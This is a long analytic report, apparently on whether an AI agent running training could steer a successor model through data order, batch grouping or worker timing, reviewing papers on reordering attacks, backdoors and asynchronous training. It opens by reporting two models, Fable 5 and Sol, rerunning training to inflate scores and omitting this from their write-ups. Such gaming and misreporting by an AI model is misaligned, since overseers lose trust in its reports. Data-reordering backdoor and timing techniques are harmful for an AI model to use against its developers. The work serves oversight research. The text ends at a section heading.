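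When Fable 5 and Sol struggled to make progress in the test, both reran nearly identical training runs so that chance would make a useless method look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The transcripts show that both models recognised that this would inflate their scores. In its write-up, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measures, while Sol omitted them. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was intentional cheating and how much was confusion.

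The models were optimizing for a score and showed no sign of trying to influence a successor's dispositions. But they used their control over which runs to launch and which result to keep, and their reports did not describe those choices fairly. A developer who learned about a training run only from the agent's summary could miss similar choices.

### Whether developers can rule out a motive

*Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* treats manipulation of successor systems as one of seven top-level risk categories. Its tests for this category mainly use written scenarios that call for long-term planning, in which a model might act to preserve its goals. Among eleven models, the rate of detected risky behaviour ranged from about 14 to 73 percent, but these figures combine all seven categories and do not measure successor manipulation alone. A choice in a written scenario is also weak evidence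 of what a model would do with a real training job. The researchers suspect that newer models may score better partly because they recognise that they are being tested.

On the broader question of motive, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment running through a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Misalignment here means pursuing aims the developers did not intend. The safeguards the report lists include automated monitoring and reviews of proposed code changes. A code review could catch an altered data loader, but it might not cover a seed or a stopping point that an agent supplies when it launches a job.

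METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to consider catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment unlikely as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based this view mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report.

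Anthropic and METR were also assessing the risk of catastrophic harm. A model could pass on a mild habit or an unrequested preference to its successor without causing anything close to that, so their agreement that the risk was low leaves this smaller possibility largely unexamined.

An argument that relies on models' limited capability weakens as models improve. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, also at METR, concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the relevant abilities were becoming harder to measure as they grew.

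## How the order of examples changes a network's weights

The same batch changes the weights differently at different points in a run because the loss is curved, so the batch's gradient depends on the current weights. If gradients didn't depend on the weights, the updates would add up to the same total in any order, as long as the learning rate stayed constant.

### Two batches in either order

Start from weights θ and take one step on batch A. The new weights are

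θ′ = θ − η g_A

where η is the learning rate and g_A is the gradient of A's loss at θ. The next step uses B's gradient at θ′ instead of at θ. For a small step, that gradient is approximately

g_B − η H_B g_A

where g_B is the gradient B would have had at θ. H_B is B's curvature matrix, also called the Hessian. It has a row and a column for every weight, and each entry gives the rate at which B's gradient for one weight changes as another weight increases. The product η H_B g_A is therefore the change in B's gradient that the step on A caused.

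Training on A and then B ends at about θ − η(g_A + g_B) + η² H_B g_A. The opposite order gives the same expression with A and B exchanged, so the gap between the two results is

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

*The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (Sweeney, 2026) proves that the error in this formula shrinks at least as fast as the cube of the learning rate. For single steps in small image classifiers, *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (Kwapong, 2026) reports measured gaps of 99 to 100 percent of the predicted size at learning rates up to 0.01.

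Suppose a network has one weight, w, which starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. A's loss is w²/2, which is lowest at 0, and B's is (w − 1)²/2, which is lowest at 1. Their gradients are w and w − 1, and both losses have a curvature of 1.

- A then B: A's gradient is 0, so the weight stays at 0. B's gradient is −1, which moves it to 0.10.
- B then A: B moves the weight to 0.10. A's gradient is now 0.10, which moves it back to 0.09.

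The gap is 0.01, which matches the formula's result, 0.1² × (1 × 0 − 1 × (−1)) = 0.01. The batch that comes last has slightly more influence on the final weights.

To use this gap, an agent would need to know which order favours the outcome it wants. Suppose a loss E measures how far the model is from some target, and g_E is its gradient. The difference in E between the two orders is about

η² g_E · (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

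where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If the answer is negative, A then B gives the lower loss on E. Sweeney used a version of this score to predict the better order of two data sources for language models. With one step on each source, it was right in 98.1 percent of instruction-tuning trials and 98.9 percent of preference-tuning trials, where guessing would get half. With twenty steps on each, accuracy fell to about 73 and 72 percent. In 1,020 trials on a Llama model it was 81.5 percent at twenty steps and 65.3 percent at fifty.

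The main language-model tests trained only 1 to 2 percent of the weights, and the method needs access to the model's gradients and curvature. An agent with that access could predict the effect of a swap over a few steps, but the predictions soon get worse. The target was a loss on a body of text or set of tasks, which is easier to specify than a disposition.

### From two batches to an epoch

For N batches, Shumailov and colleagues use an expansion that Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, had derived:

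θ_end ≈ θ₁ − η Σ gⱼ + η² Σ Hⱼ gₖ

All gradients and curvatures here are evaluated at the starting weights θ₁. The sum of gradients gⱼ includes every batch once, so it is the same in any order. The sum of products Hⱼ gₖ includes every pair in which batch k comes before batch j, so it depends on the order.

The agent's 1,000 sealed batches form 499,500 pairs. Swapping two neighbouring batches reverses one pair, while moving the first batch to the end reverses 999.

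Every possible order has a reverse, in which each pair of examples appears the other way round. The average over all orders is therefore fixed, and Smith and colleagues show that it acts like training on a slightly different loss, which adds a penalty for large gradients on individual batches. When they added this penalty explicitly while training an image classifier at a low learning rate, its test accuracy improved. Shuffled training already includes this effect, so it is part of p₀, the baseline under random orders. The agent controls only how far the weight departs from the average. In the worked case, the average is 0.095, and the agent can move the weight by 0.005 either way.

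LeDoux cites Beneventano's *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (2023) as showing that each order has its own penalty of this kind. But the paper's main theorems also concern the average over shuffles. They compare ordinary shuffling, which uses every example once per epoch, with drawing each batch independently. Under shuffling, the batches still to come depend on those already used. This dependence adds a steady drift, which an agent does not choose, towards regions where the examples' gradients differ less.

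The expansion is reliable only if the learning rate times the number of steps is small, which Smith and colleagues call an extreme approximation. Beneventano lists common image-training setups in which this product ranges from 0.004 to 470 for one epoch. At the high end, the terms the expansion leaves out could easily matter more than those it keeps.

### When the gap fades and when it grows

In the worked case, fifty more steps on either loss almost erase the effect of order. Each step multiplies the gap by 0.9, so it shrinks from 0.01 to 0.01 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.00005.

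Beneventano's analysis contains the general version of this factor. Each step on a batch with curvature H multiplies an earlier small displacement by

I − ηH

where I is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged. In a direction with moderate upward curvature the factor is below 1, so the effect fades. In a flat direction it is close to 1, and the effect can last for a long time. Where the loss curves downwards, as on a ridge, the factor is above 1 and the effect grows.

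The effect of earlier examples fades as training continues, so the last examples have an advantage. Kwapong trained small networks on pairs of image tasks, A and B, in both orders, with hundreds of steps on each task. The amount a network forgot of task A almost exactly matched the difference in A's loss between the two orders. Kwapong notes that this is nearly true by construction, because a network that learns A last ends near its best performance on A. Among tasks the networks had learned well, training on B lowered average accuracy on A by about 1 percentage point when the tasks had separate outputs, and by 19 to 35 points when they shared outputs. An agent could therefore give its favoured batches more influence by putting them at the end, but ordinary training afterwards would tend to wear away the advantage.

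A loss with more than one valley can preserve the difference. Suppose that after A and B the run continues on

L(w) = ((w − 0.095)² − 1)² / 4

This loss has minima at −0.905 and 1.095, with a local maximum between them at 0.095. Training on A then B has left the weight at 0.10, just to the right of the maximum, while training on B then A has left it at 0.09, just to the left. Near the maximum, each further step multiplies the gap between the two weights by about 1.1. After fifty steps the gap has grown from 0.01 to about 1, and after a hundred the two weights are practically at opposite minima.

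This happens only because the ridge lies between 0.09 and 0.10. Order can decide the outcome of a particular run, but it gives an agent very little control over runs in general. If the starting weight were drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, the gap after two steps would still be 0.01, but the order would decide the valley for only about 0.6 percent of starting points. An agent that always chose A then B would raise the share of runs ending in the right-hand valley from 50 percent to 50.3 percent.

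Real networks show this sensitivity. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of image classifiers from the same starting weights, with different data orders and different random alterations to the images. They then mixed each pair's final weights in varying proportions and measured the error. If two networks lie in the same valley, the mixtures should do about as well as the originals. For all but the smallest network, the mixtures became as bad as random guessing. The two copies did end in the same valley when they shared enough of the early training, about the first 3 percent for ResNet-20 and 20 percent for the larger ResNet-50.

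Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed all other randomness and made one small change to the weights. At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to send a network to a different valley. The same change had much less effect 0.5 percent of the way through training. At the start, random changes in any direction had about the same effect as a simulated extra training step, which suggests that it is easy at that stage to send a network to a different valley but hard to choose which one.

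A successor's sensitive period may continue after pretraining ends. Kwok and colleagues found that language models with more pretraining were sometimes less stable when fine-tuned than those with less. LeDoux expects each feature to be most sensitive to order while it is forming, whenever that happens, although the supporting experiment followed only one feature. Neither result shows that different valleys correspond to different dispositions.

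### Effects that add up and effects that cancel

A larger influence would have to come from many small effects. If 1,000 steps each push the weights by one unit in the same direction, the total is 1,000 units. If each push is equally likely to go either way, most cancel and the total is typically about 32, the square root of 1,000. The total therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps when the pushes are aligned, but only in proportion to its square root when they are random. LeDoux uses this difference to explain why a small network learned modular arithmetic from examples in a fixed order but not from freshly shuffled ones.

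The total effect grows in proportion to the number of steps only if earlier effects do not fade. If each step multiplies them by 0.9, as in the worked case, aligned pushes never total more than 10 units, however long the run, and random ones settle at about 2.3. A consistent order then has only about a fourfold advantage. The agent can gain the large advantage only in directions where the loss is nearly flat, and only if it can keep the effects aligned as the weights move.

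The agent must also use every batch once, so it cannot keep repeating a helpful one. Li, Lyu and Liu (2025), in *A Unified Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Data Permutations*, use a quantity called the order error to describe the effect order can have under that restriction. At each point in an epoch, they add up the differences between the gradients so far and the average gradient. The order error is the largest size this running total reaches.

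Suppose 500 batches have gradients one unit above the average and 500 have gradients one unit below it. If all the high ones come first, the running total of these differences reaches 500. In a random order it typically reaches about 27, and if high and low alternate it never exceeds 1. Li and colleagues prove that upper limits on the order error follow the same pattern in general. The limit is proportional to N for an arbitrary order, roughly proportional to √N for a random one, and nearly independent of N for a carefully balanced one.

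### Choosing an order for speed

GraB, short for gradient balancing, looks for balanced orders of examples. Lu, Guo and De Sa (2022) designed it to make training converge faster than random shuffling does.

During an epoch, the program subtracts the previous epoch's average gradient from each example's gradient. It gives the difference a plus or minus sign, whichever keeps the running total of signed differences smaller. In the next epoch, the examples marked plus come first in their existing order, followed by those marked minus in reverse order. Repeating this tends to spread opposing gradients evenly through the epoch. Because the program does not store every gradient, it uses less than 1 percent of the memory of an earlier method that picked examples one at a time.

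Lu and colleagues measure convergence by the average squared size of the gradient, which approaches zero as training settles. For n examples and T total steps, the main term in their guarantee for GraB falls as T^(−2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. The corresponding guarantee for random shuffling is larger by a factor of n^(1/3), which is 10 for 1,000 examples. These guarantees are upper limits, but GraB also trained faster in most of their tests on image classifiers and small language models.

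GraB is good evidence that a program can choose an order of examples with a useful and predictable effect. However, GraB speeds up training by reducing the influence of order, while an agent trying to favour a disposition would need that influence to build up in a chosen direction.

Two further results suggest that the sealed agent would find this difficult. Lu and colleagues took the order from the end of one GraB run and used it throughout a new one. This worked about as well as GraB on a problem with a single minimum, but not on a neural network, where they explain that a good order depends on which minimum the run is approaching. They also note that rearranging whole batches helps less than rearranging single examples, because there are fewer units to arrange. GraB also needs gradients from an earlier epoch, and a single-epoch pretraining run like Olmo 3's has no earlier epoch.

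### What makes the effect larger or smaller

**Learning rate.** The difference in weights from swapping two batches grows with the square of the learning rate. Under plain gradient descent, a swap late in training, when the rate has fallen to a tenth of its peak, has about a hundredth of the immediate effect, but that effect has less time to fade.

A changing learning rate makes order matter more directly, because the sum of gradients then depends on order too. If the rate in the worked case is 0.1 for the first step and 0.05 for the second, A then B ends at 0.05 and B then A at 0.095. The gap is 4.5 times as large as before and in the opposite direction. For an agent that orders a whole run, the changing rate could easily matter more than curvature. It matters much less for 1,000 consecutive steps in the middle of a run of 1.5 million, where the rate barely changes.

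**Batch size.** Swapping two batches has no effect if they have the same gradient and curvature. Large batches filled at random are very similar, because averaging removes most of the differences between examples. If batches of 4 million tokens were well mixed, the agent could therefore change the weights very little by reordering them, but it could change them much more if each batch came from a single source. Kwok and colleagues also found that larger batches and a slower initial rise in the learning rate made training more stable. But developers often raise the learning rate along with the batch size, which offsets some of the benefit.

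Many training programs use momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next. Beneventano notes that if 90 percent carries over, a gradient eventually moves the weights ten times as far as it would in a single step. By the formula above, this multiplies the effect of swapping two distant batches by up to a hundred at the same nominal learning rate. For neighbouring batches the factor is only about ten, because the program computes the second gradient before most of the first one's effect has reached the weights.

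Adaptive optimisers such as Adam scale each weight's update according to the size of its recent gradients. The scaling applied to one batch therefore depends on the batches before it, so order can matter even where the loss has no curvature. LeDoux argues that Adam could strengthen or weaken a consistent ordering effect but does not analyse this fully. In Kwok and colleagues' tests on image classifiers, Adam made training less stable.

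**Number of epochs.** If a program repeats the same order in every epoch, the order's effects can accumulate. Ten epochs could give up to ten times the effect of one, compared with about three times if the examples are reshuffled before each epoch. Smith and colleagues show that running a second epoch in exactly the reverse order cancels the part of the weight change that depends on the order, as long as the steps are small. Neither effect is possible in a single-epoch run.

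## Experiments that rearranged the training data

In theory, the order of well-mixed batches should matter little in a single pass through the data, and more when the order repeats or the batches differ a lot. Experiments broadly support this. But most of them also changed something besides the order, usually which examples shared a batch, so their main results are unreliable evidence of what an agent with sealed batches could do.

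### Attacks on image and news classifiers

Shumailov and colleagues introduced attacks that rearrange training data without altering it. They tested these attacks on three standard datasets: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 categories, and AGNews, which contains news articles on a few broad topics.

The attacker controls the software that supplies the batches but cannot see the model. It trains a smaller surrogate model on the same batches and uses the surrogate's loss to guess which data the real model predicts badly. The surrogate can be much weaker than the real model. For CIFAR-10, the surrogate was LeNet-5, a design from the 1990s, and the real model was ResNet-18. After collecting data for an epoch, the attacker sorts it by loss, from low to high, from high to low, or in one of two patterns that alternate between the extremes.

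In pure reordering, the attacker sorts whole batches. In reshuffling, it sorts individual examples and cuts the sorted list into new batches. The paper describes reshuffling as a change of order inside batches, which would have no effect by itself, but the published algorithm regroups the examples. The third operation, replacement, is a form of selection.

The table gives accuracy on new data, in percent, for batches of 32. Each range covers the four ways of sorting. "Replayed" means the attacker kept reusing the batches from the first epoch, and "fresh" means the software drew new ones every epoch.

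| Dataset | Ordinary training | Reordered, replayed | Reordered, fresh | Regrouped, replayed | Regrouped, fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5 | 78.2–79.7 | 89.4–90.3 | 26.1–31.0 | 10.6–35.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.6 | 51.5–54.0 | 72.4–74.9 | 18.0–31.4 | 56.6–62.4 |
| AGNews | 90.9 | 90.4–91.8 | 90.1–91.0 | 56.5–89.2 | 49.7–88.5 |

The paper's main results come from the replayed runs, in which reordering alone lowered scores by 11 to 12 points on CIFAR-10 and 22 to 24 on CIFAR-100. On AGNews it did almost no harm, and three of the four sorted runs scored slightly higher than ordinary training.

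Regrouping the examples did far more damage, reducing CIFAR-10 accuracy to between 26 and 31 percent. Those figures understate the effect, because the paper reports each model's best accuracy and these models peaked in the first epoch, before the sorting began. Afterwards the image models did little better than random guessing.

Averaging explains much of the difference. The average loss of 32 randomly chosen examples varies about a sixth as much as the loss of a single example (√32 is about 5.7), so an attacker who sorts random batches has little variation to exploit. An attacker who sorts single examples can create batches whose losses are all low or all high. Shumailov and colleagues give essentially the same explanation.

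### Replayed batches

The loss of 11 to 12 points on CIFAR-10 does not measure the effect of order alone. Image models usually train with data augmentation, which randomly crops and rotates each picture every time it is used, so the model rarely trains on exactly the same image twice. In the replayed runs, the attacker stored the cropped and rotated pictures from the first epoch and reused them for the rest of training. The CIFAR-10 models reached more than 99 percent accuracy on these stored pictures but did worse on new ones, as one would expect from training for too long on too little variety.

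In the fresh runs, reported in an appendix to the paper, pure reordering lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on CIFAR-100 across the three batch sizes tested. Each figure comes from one run, and Shumailov and colleagues put the standard deviation for image accuracy at 1 to 3 points. Eleven of the twelve CIFAR-100 runs were less accurate than ordinary training with the same batch size, which is weak evidence of a small effect. But all twelve were compared with the same three ordinary runs, and slightly high accuracy by chance in those three could produce the same pattern.

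The results do not include a run that replayed the stored batches in random order, which would have shown how much of the damage came from replaying alone. The fresh runs suggest that most of it did. The AGNews result fits this explanation, because replaying did no harm there and text has no crops or rotations to repeat.

Regrouping remained harmful with fresh data. CIFAR-10 accuracy never rose above about 35 percent, and CIFAR-100 lost 13 to 19 points.

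The agent with 1,000 sealed batches goes through them once and cannot regroup anything, so the fresh reordering runs match its situation most closely. Those runs suggest that the agent could lower the successor's accuracy slightly, if at all.

Shumailov and colleagues also confined the attack to a single epoch, the tenth of a hundred, and used random order for the rest. Sorting whole batches from low to high loss in that epoch left final accuracy about 3 points lower. When every batch held pictures of only one class, the damage was much worse, and the model had not fully recovered 90 epochs later. So a brief disturbance can have lasting effects, although the 3-point loss from pure reordering is at the edge of what chance could produce.

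### Backdoors from selected examples

Lowering accuracy is very different from giving a model a particular behaviour. Shumailov and colleagues came closer to the latter with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a certain trigger. Here the trigger was a pattern covering about 30 percent of a picture, and the behaviour was to put any picture with that pattern into a class the attacker had chosen.

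When the attacker could add altered images to the training data, the trigger worked more than 99 percent of the time. With only natural, correctly labelled images, it worked 91 percent of the time for an attacker with access to the model (white-box) and 68 percent for one without (black-box). An unattacked model puts about 10 percent of the images in the chosen class by chance.

The attacker selected which natural images went into certain batches, although the paper lists these results under "Only reordered natural data". An agent that cannot change the contents of its batches could not do this, but an agent in a real pipeline might if it is allowed to skip, repeat or replace data.

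The 91 and 68 percent figures are also the best of several results. The white-box result fell to 69 percent with batches of 128, and success varied widely with the target class. Another trigger, made of nine white lines, worked only 22 to 34 percent of the time with access to the model and 16 to 18 percent without. In all these cases, accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed, so a routine accuracy test would probably have missed the backdoor.

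### One hundred digits out of sixty thousand

A more recent attack moves only a handful of examples. In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and a simple network whose units output zero whenever their input is negative. If a unit's input is negative for every example, no gradient passes through it, and it may never recover. The attack starts training with a sequence of examples meant to push units into that state.

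With 100 chosen digits at the front, accuracy after five epochs was 95.04 percent, compared with 95.93 percent in ordinary training. Li and colleagues call the effect modest and note that they ran each condition only once. The drop in accuracy only loosely tracks the number of digits moved. Moving 20 digits lowered accuracy by 0.54 percentage points, and moving 50 lowered it by 0.26. Moving individual digits can also change which ones share a batch.

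The same paper also tested an attack that changed the content of the training data. Adding 200 synthetic digits, a third of a percent of the data, lowered accuracy to about 86 to 88 percent in most conditions, even though the training program shuffled all the data. This drop was roughly ten times the loss from reordering.

### Addition on a clock with 9,973 hours

LeDoux reports a much larger effect on a very different task. A small transformer, the type of network used in language models, learned to add two numbers modulo 9,973. In this kind of addition, the total starts again from zero when it reaches 9,973, like the hours on a clock.

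LeDoux trained on 300,000 of the about 100 million possible pairs of numbers, or 0.3 percent, and tested on a million others. Four runs used the same pairs, starting weights and settings, and differed only in how they arranged the pairs.

| Name | Arrangement | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Stride | Sorted by the first number's remainder after division by 99, the same in every epoch | 99.5% by epoch 487 |
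| Fixed-random | One random shuffle, the same in every epoch | 99.5% by epoch 659 |
| Random | A new shuffle in every epoch | 0.30% after 5,000 epochs |
| Target | Sorted by the answer, the same in every epoch | 0.01% after 5,000 epochs |

Guessing would be correct 0.01 percent of the time. The Random model memorised all of its training pairs but could not add new ones. The Target model failed to memorise even its training pairs.

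LeDoux repeated the Stride and Fixed-random runs with six seeds each. All reached high accuracy within 700 epochs except one Stride run, which stalled at 20 to 25 percent. LeDoux ran Random and Target only once each. The Random run's failure is not surprising, since networks on tasks like this often memorise first and generalise only much later, a delay known as grokking. Still, the contrast between 99.5 and 0.30 percent depends on a single baseline run.

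### Where the frequency 101 comes from

The most interesting result is a number that LeDoux found in the Stride model's weights. The network represents each number from 0 to 9,972 by a list of learned values. These values can rise and fall like waves as the numbers increase, and a wave's frequency is how many times it repeats over the whole range. Waves are useful here because adding hours on a clock amounts to adding angles. Since 9,973 is prime, a wave of any whole-number frequency is usable, and nothing in the task favors one over another.

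The strongest frequency in the Stride model was 101. The Stride arrangement groups pairs whose first number is 0, 99, 198, 297 and so on, followed by those with 1, 100, 199 and so on. A wave that repeats every 99 numbers has nearly the same value at every number in such a group. It repeats 9973 / 99 ≈ 100.7 times over the range, and the nearest whole number is 101.

No single example contains this information. The pair 250 and 4,000, with the answer 4,250, is unrelated to 99. LeDoux also tried other strides in short runs. Strides of 50 and 150 produced the predicted frequencies of 199 and 66. The frequency 101 also appeared with all six seeds, including the run that stalled, even though each seed used different pairs and starting weights.

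This is strong evidence that the arrangement of training data can predictably determine a specific feature of a network. It goes well beyond showing that a bad order lowers accuracy. However, LeDoux could design the arrangement only because mathematicians understand the task completely, and nobody has a comparable formula for a language model's preferences.

### Sequence or grouping

The Stride arrangement changes batch composition as well as order. Each first number occurs in about 30 of the 300,000 pairs, so a batch of 256 neighbouring pairs from the sorted list covers only about nine different first numbers, spaced 99 apart. A randomly filled batch would cover around 250. Someone could therefore work out the number 99 from one Stride batch alone.

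The frequency 101 could therefore come from the grouping of examples, the order of the groups, or both. LeDoux leaves separating the two effects to future work.

A useful further run would keep the Stride batches intact but shuffle their order in every epoch. If the frequency 101 still appeared, grouping would be enough to produce it. A second would fill the batches at random once, then search for an order of them that produces a chosen frequency. Only the second run would match what the agent with sealed batches is allowed to do.

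The Target run has the same problem. Each of its batches covers only eight or nine neighbouring answers, much like the single-class batches that did so much damage in the image experiments. The run may have failed more because its batches were one-sided than because of their order.

Fixed-random is more informative because its batches contain a random mix. It differs from Random only in repeating one arrangement, so repetition clearly matters. But it repeats the grouping and the sequence together hundreds of times, so the result does not show which of them the model needs. LeDoux also warns that the task is unusually forgiving. Almost any fixed arrangement of numbers on a clock contains some frequency that helps with addition, and there is no reason to expect this of text.

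### The 85 percent figure

LeDoux estimates that order accounts for about 85 percent of the gradient's squared length. LeDoux recorded the average gradient over an epoch, restored the weights from before that epoch, and ran three freshly shuffled epochs, each starting from those weights. The part of the original gradient that lies along the average direction of the three shuffled gradients counts as content, and the rest counts as ordering.

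This share was 83 percent for Stride, 84 for Fixed-random, 87 for Random and 89 for Target. It includes every difference between one epoch's gradient and the average of a few others, so it does not measure how much a model learns from order. Random, which had a new shuffle every epoch, had a higher share than Stride and Fixed-random, the two models that learned to add, but nearly all of the difference in its gradients was noise that later epochs cancelled.

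LeDoux makes the same distinction between a measurable ordering component and a smaller ordering signal that has a lasting effect on the weights. The experiment gives no percentage for the signal.

### When the data are less sparse

The effect shrinks a great deal when the training examples contain enough information by themselves. LeDoux repeated the comparison with addition modulo 97, using about a quarter of all possible pairs and five seeds for each arrangement. Every arrangement tested then learned the task, including a new shuffle in every epoch. With the same weight decay as in the main experiment, Stride and Fixed-random each took 230 epochs and Random took 253, a saving of about 9 percent. (Weight decay pulls all the weights slightly towards zero at each step, which tends to discourage memorising.)

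With a tenth of that weight decay, all three were much slower, and the saving from a fixed order grew to 23 percent for Stride and 32 percent for Fixed-random. LeDoux concludes that order matters most where content gives the model too little information. This is consistent with a proof LeDoux cites, in which Rajput, Lee and Papailiopoulos show that the best order can be exponentially better than a random one or no better at all, depending on the type of function.

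Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur's *When Do Curricula Work?* (2021) raises a possible objection. According to LeDoux, it reports thousands of experiments on ordering, which found only marginal benefits on clean data. LeDoux replies that those experiments reshuffled the examples within each stage, so no consistent effect could build up. That may be right, but then the large effect depends on repeating an order exactly, which doesn't happen in a single pass through the data.

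LeDoux published the code, data and final weights, and says the main results take less than 36 hours to reproduce on a single graphics processor. No independent replication appears to have come out by early December 2026.

### One pass through a language model's data

Large language models train on most of their pretraining data only once or a few times, but the order of that data could still affect them. In the Stride model, the frequency 101 was already the strongest by the third epoch, after about 3,500 steps, long before the model could add new pairs. The arrangement can therefore leave a trace fairly early, at least when batches are heavily sorted.

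Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, come much closer to real pretraining. They trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, on 300 billion tokens in a single pass. The models had from 14 million to 1 billion weights. The text came in fixed samples of 2,048 tokens, and only the order of the samples changed. One order was random. The others sorted the samples by the age at which people learn the words, by how common the words are, or by how varied the verbs are. (The largest model had only the random and verb orders.)

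Elgaar and Amiri compared the runs by summarising each model's weights at intervals and using a statistical model to divide training into phases. The models went through the same phases whatever the order of the training data, but the time they spent in each phase varied. Sorting the data made gradients less noisy in models with up to 70 million weights, and prevented a late deterioration in the output layer in models with up to 160 million. The differences between orders had narrowed by 410 million weights.

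Sorting the samples also changes which ones are grouped together and the mix of sources over time. Sorting by word frequency, for example, put more code from GitHub near the start and more general web text near the end. Elgaar and Amiri therefore do not attribute the effects to language difficulty alone.

When one small model was trained with the verb order reversed, much of the gain in accuracy disappeared. This comparison changes little besides the order of the batches, since a sorted list and its reverse divide into nearly the same batches. It is some of the best evidence that batch order can affect a language model trained in a single pass. However, part of the difference may come from the changing learning rate. The batches also differed from one another far more than ordinary ones do, because sorting had filled each with similar text.

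### Separating selection from order

Curriculum learning, which usually presents easier examples before harder ones, often changes both which examples a model sees and when it sees them. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) tries to separate these effects using three curriculum runs that reached their best performance early and then declined. For each run, the researchers shuffled the data used up to the best point and trained a new model on it.

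The shuffled models did better than a model trained on the full dataset in random order, so leaving out the hardest examples helped by itself. The original curriculum runs did better still, which suggests that the arrangement also helped. However, the comparison somewhat favours the curriculum because the researchers picked the best point in those runs. Shuffling also changes which examples are batched together, so the extra gain reflects the combined effect of order and batch composition.

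*Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples* (2026) measured how the order of training examples affects small fine-tuning runs. The researchers drew ten subsets of training data and fine-tuned a translation model on ten different shuffles of each, giving 100 models. Models from the same subset saw the same examples, so the choice of examples cannot explain the differences between them. Shuffling alone produced a large variance in translation quality. The subsets held only 100 or 500 examples, so there were few training steps over which random effects could cancel out.

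Pretraining seems to be steadier. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) examines which kinds of text contribute most and least to the PolyPythias models at different points in training. The broad pattern was much the same for every seed, except in one run where learning failed. Runs that varied the starting weights and the data order separately suggest that data order may cause somewhat more variation.

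### How many runs a test needs

Small differences between training orders are hard to tell from noise. Sweeney (2026) measured this in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* by fine-tuning a Llama model with about a billion weights on 25 shuffles of each of two mixes of mathematics and code. The aim was to find which mix gave the lower loss on new text.

At the highest learning rate, the standard deviation in loss due to shuffling was 0.0042, more than three times the average difference between the mixes. A comparison that used one shuffle of each mix reversed the result about 44 percent of the time, compared with about 17 percent at the lowest learning rate. These differences in loss are tiny, but many of the effects that researchers attribute to order are also tiny.

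By Sweeney's formula, reliably detecting a difference as large as the standard deviation takes about 16 runs per condition, and detecting one half that size takes about 63. Most of the attack experiments on images had one run per condition. That is enough to establish that regrouping can ruin an image classifier, but not that reordering lowers its accuracy by a point or two.

Sweeney also shows that with momentum, the effect of order over a short stretch of training is proportional to the learning rate instead of its square, which makes it larger. With a standard momentum setting and a stretch of 16 steps, the first gradient has had about 81 percent of its eventual effect on the weights by the end, and the last has had only 10 percent. If training continues, the later gradients mostly catch up, so this extra order effect should matter mainly in the last few dozen steps of a run. It would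 largely disappear for an agent whose batches come earlier.

### Predicting an order without training on it

*Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closer than any of these experiments to giving an agent a practical way to choose among the enormous number of orders for 1,000 batches. Its method deals with the sealed case, in which the batches stay the same and only their order changes, within a single epoch.

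The developer trains the model once, with the batches in any order, and saves the weights after each batch. The program then calculates how every batch would change the weights at each saved point. It can use these results to estimate the final weights for a new order without training again. Yang and colleagues use the estimates to search for the order that gives the best predictions on a validation set.

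The preparation takes a lot of computing. For 1,000 batches there are a million combinations of batch and saved point, so the method needs at least as many gradient calculations as 1,000 ordinary passes through the data. An agent could not easily do this much computing unnoticed if the developers monitor its chip use. The estimates also rely on approximations around the original run, which should become less accurate as a new order moves the weights further from it. The agent would also need a numerical score for the disposition it wanted, whereas Yang and colleagues searched only for better text prediction.

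## When the speed of workers changes the model

In asynchronous training, the speed of each machine affects the final weights, whereas a pause between steps of synchronous training does not. This is the closest that training comes to a true timing channel. An agent could change the model just by slowing some machines down, even if it couldn't choose the order of the batches.

### Late updates

Asynchronous training uses several workers, which are copies of the training program that share one set of weights. Each worker reads the weights, computes a gradient for its own batch and then changes the shared weights, whatever the other workers have done in the meantime. Suppose two workers both read θ₀. The first to finish moves the weights to θ₁, and the second then moves them to

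θ₂ = θ₁ − η ∇L₂(θ₀)

The second update is stale, meaning the worker calculated it from weights that have since changed. Synchronous training would instead use the gradient at θ₁.

For example, a single weight might start at w = 1, with the loss w²/2 and a learning rate of 0.1. The gradient is w, so twenty steps taken one after another, each smaller than the last, bring the weight down to about 0.12. If twenty workers instead read the weight while it is still 1 and all write back later, each subtracts 0.1. The weight ends at −1, as far from the minimum as it started, even though each worker computed the correct gradient for the weight it read.

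*Game of Threads* (Sanchez Vicarte, Schreiber and colleagues, 2020) explains that asynchronous training usually works because workers run at similar speeds on average, so most updates come from recent weights. Its experiments show what can happen when somebody controls those speeds.

### An operating system that can only pause and resume

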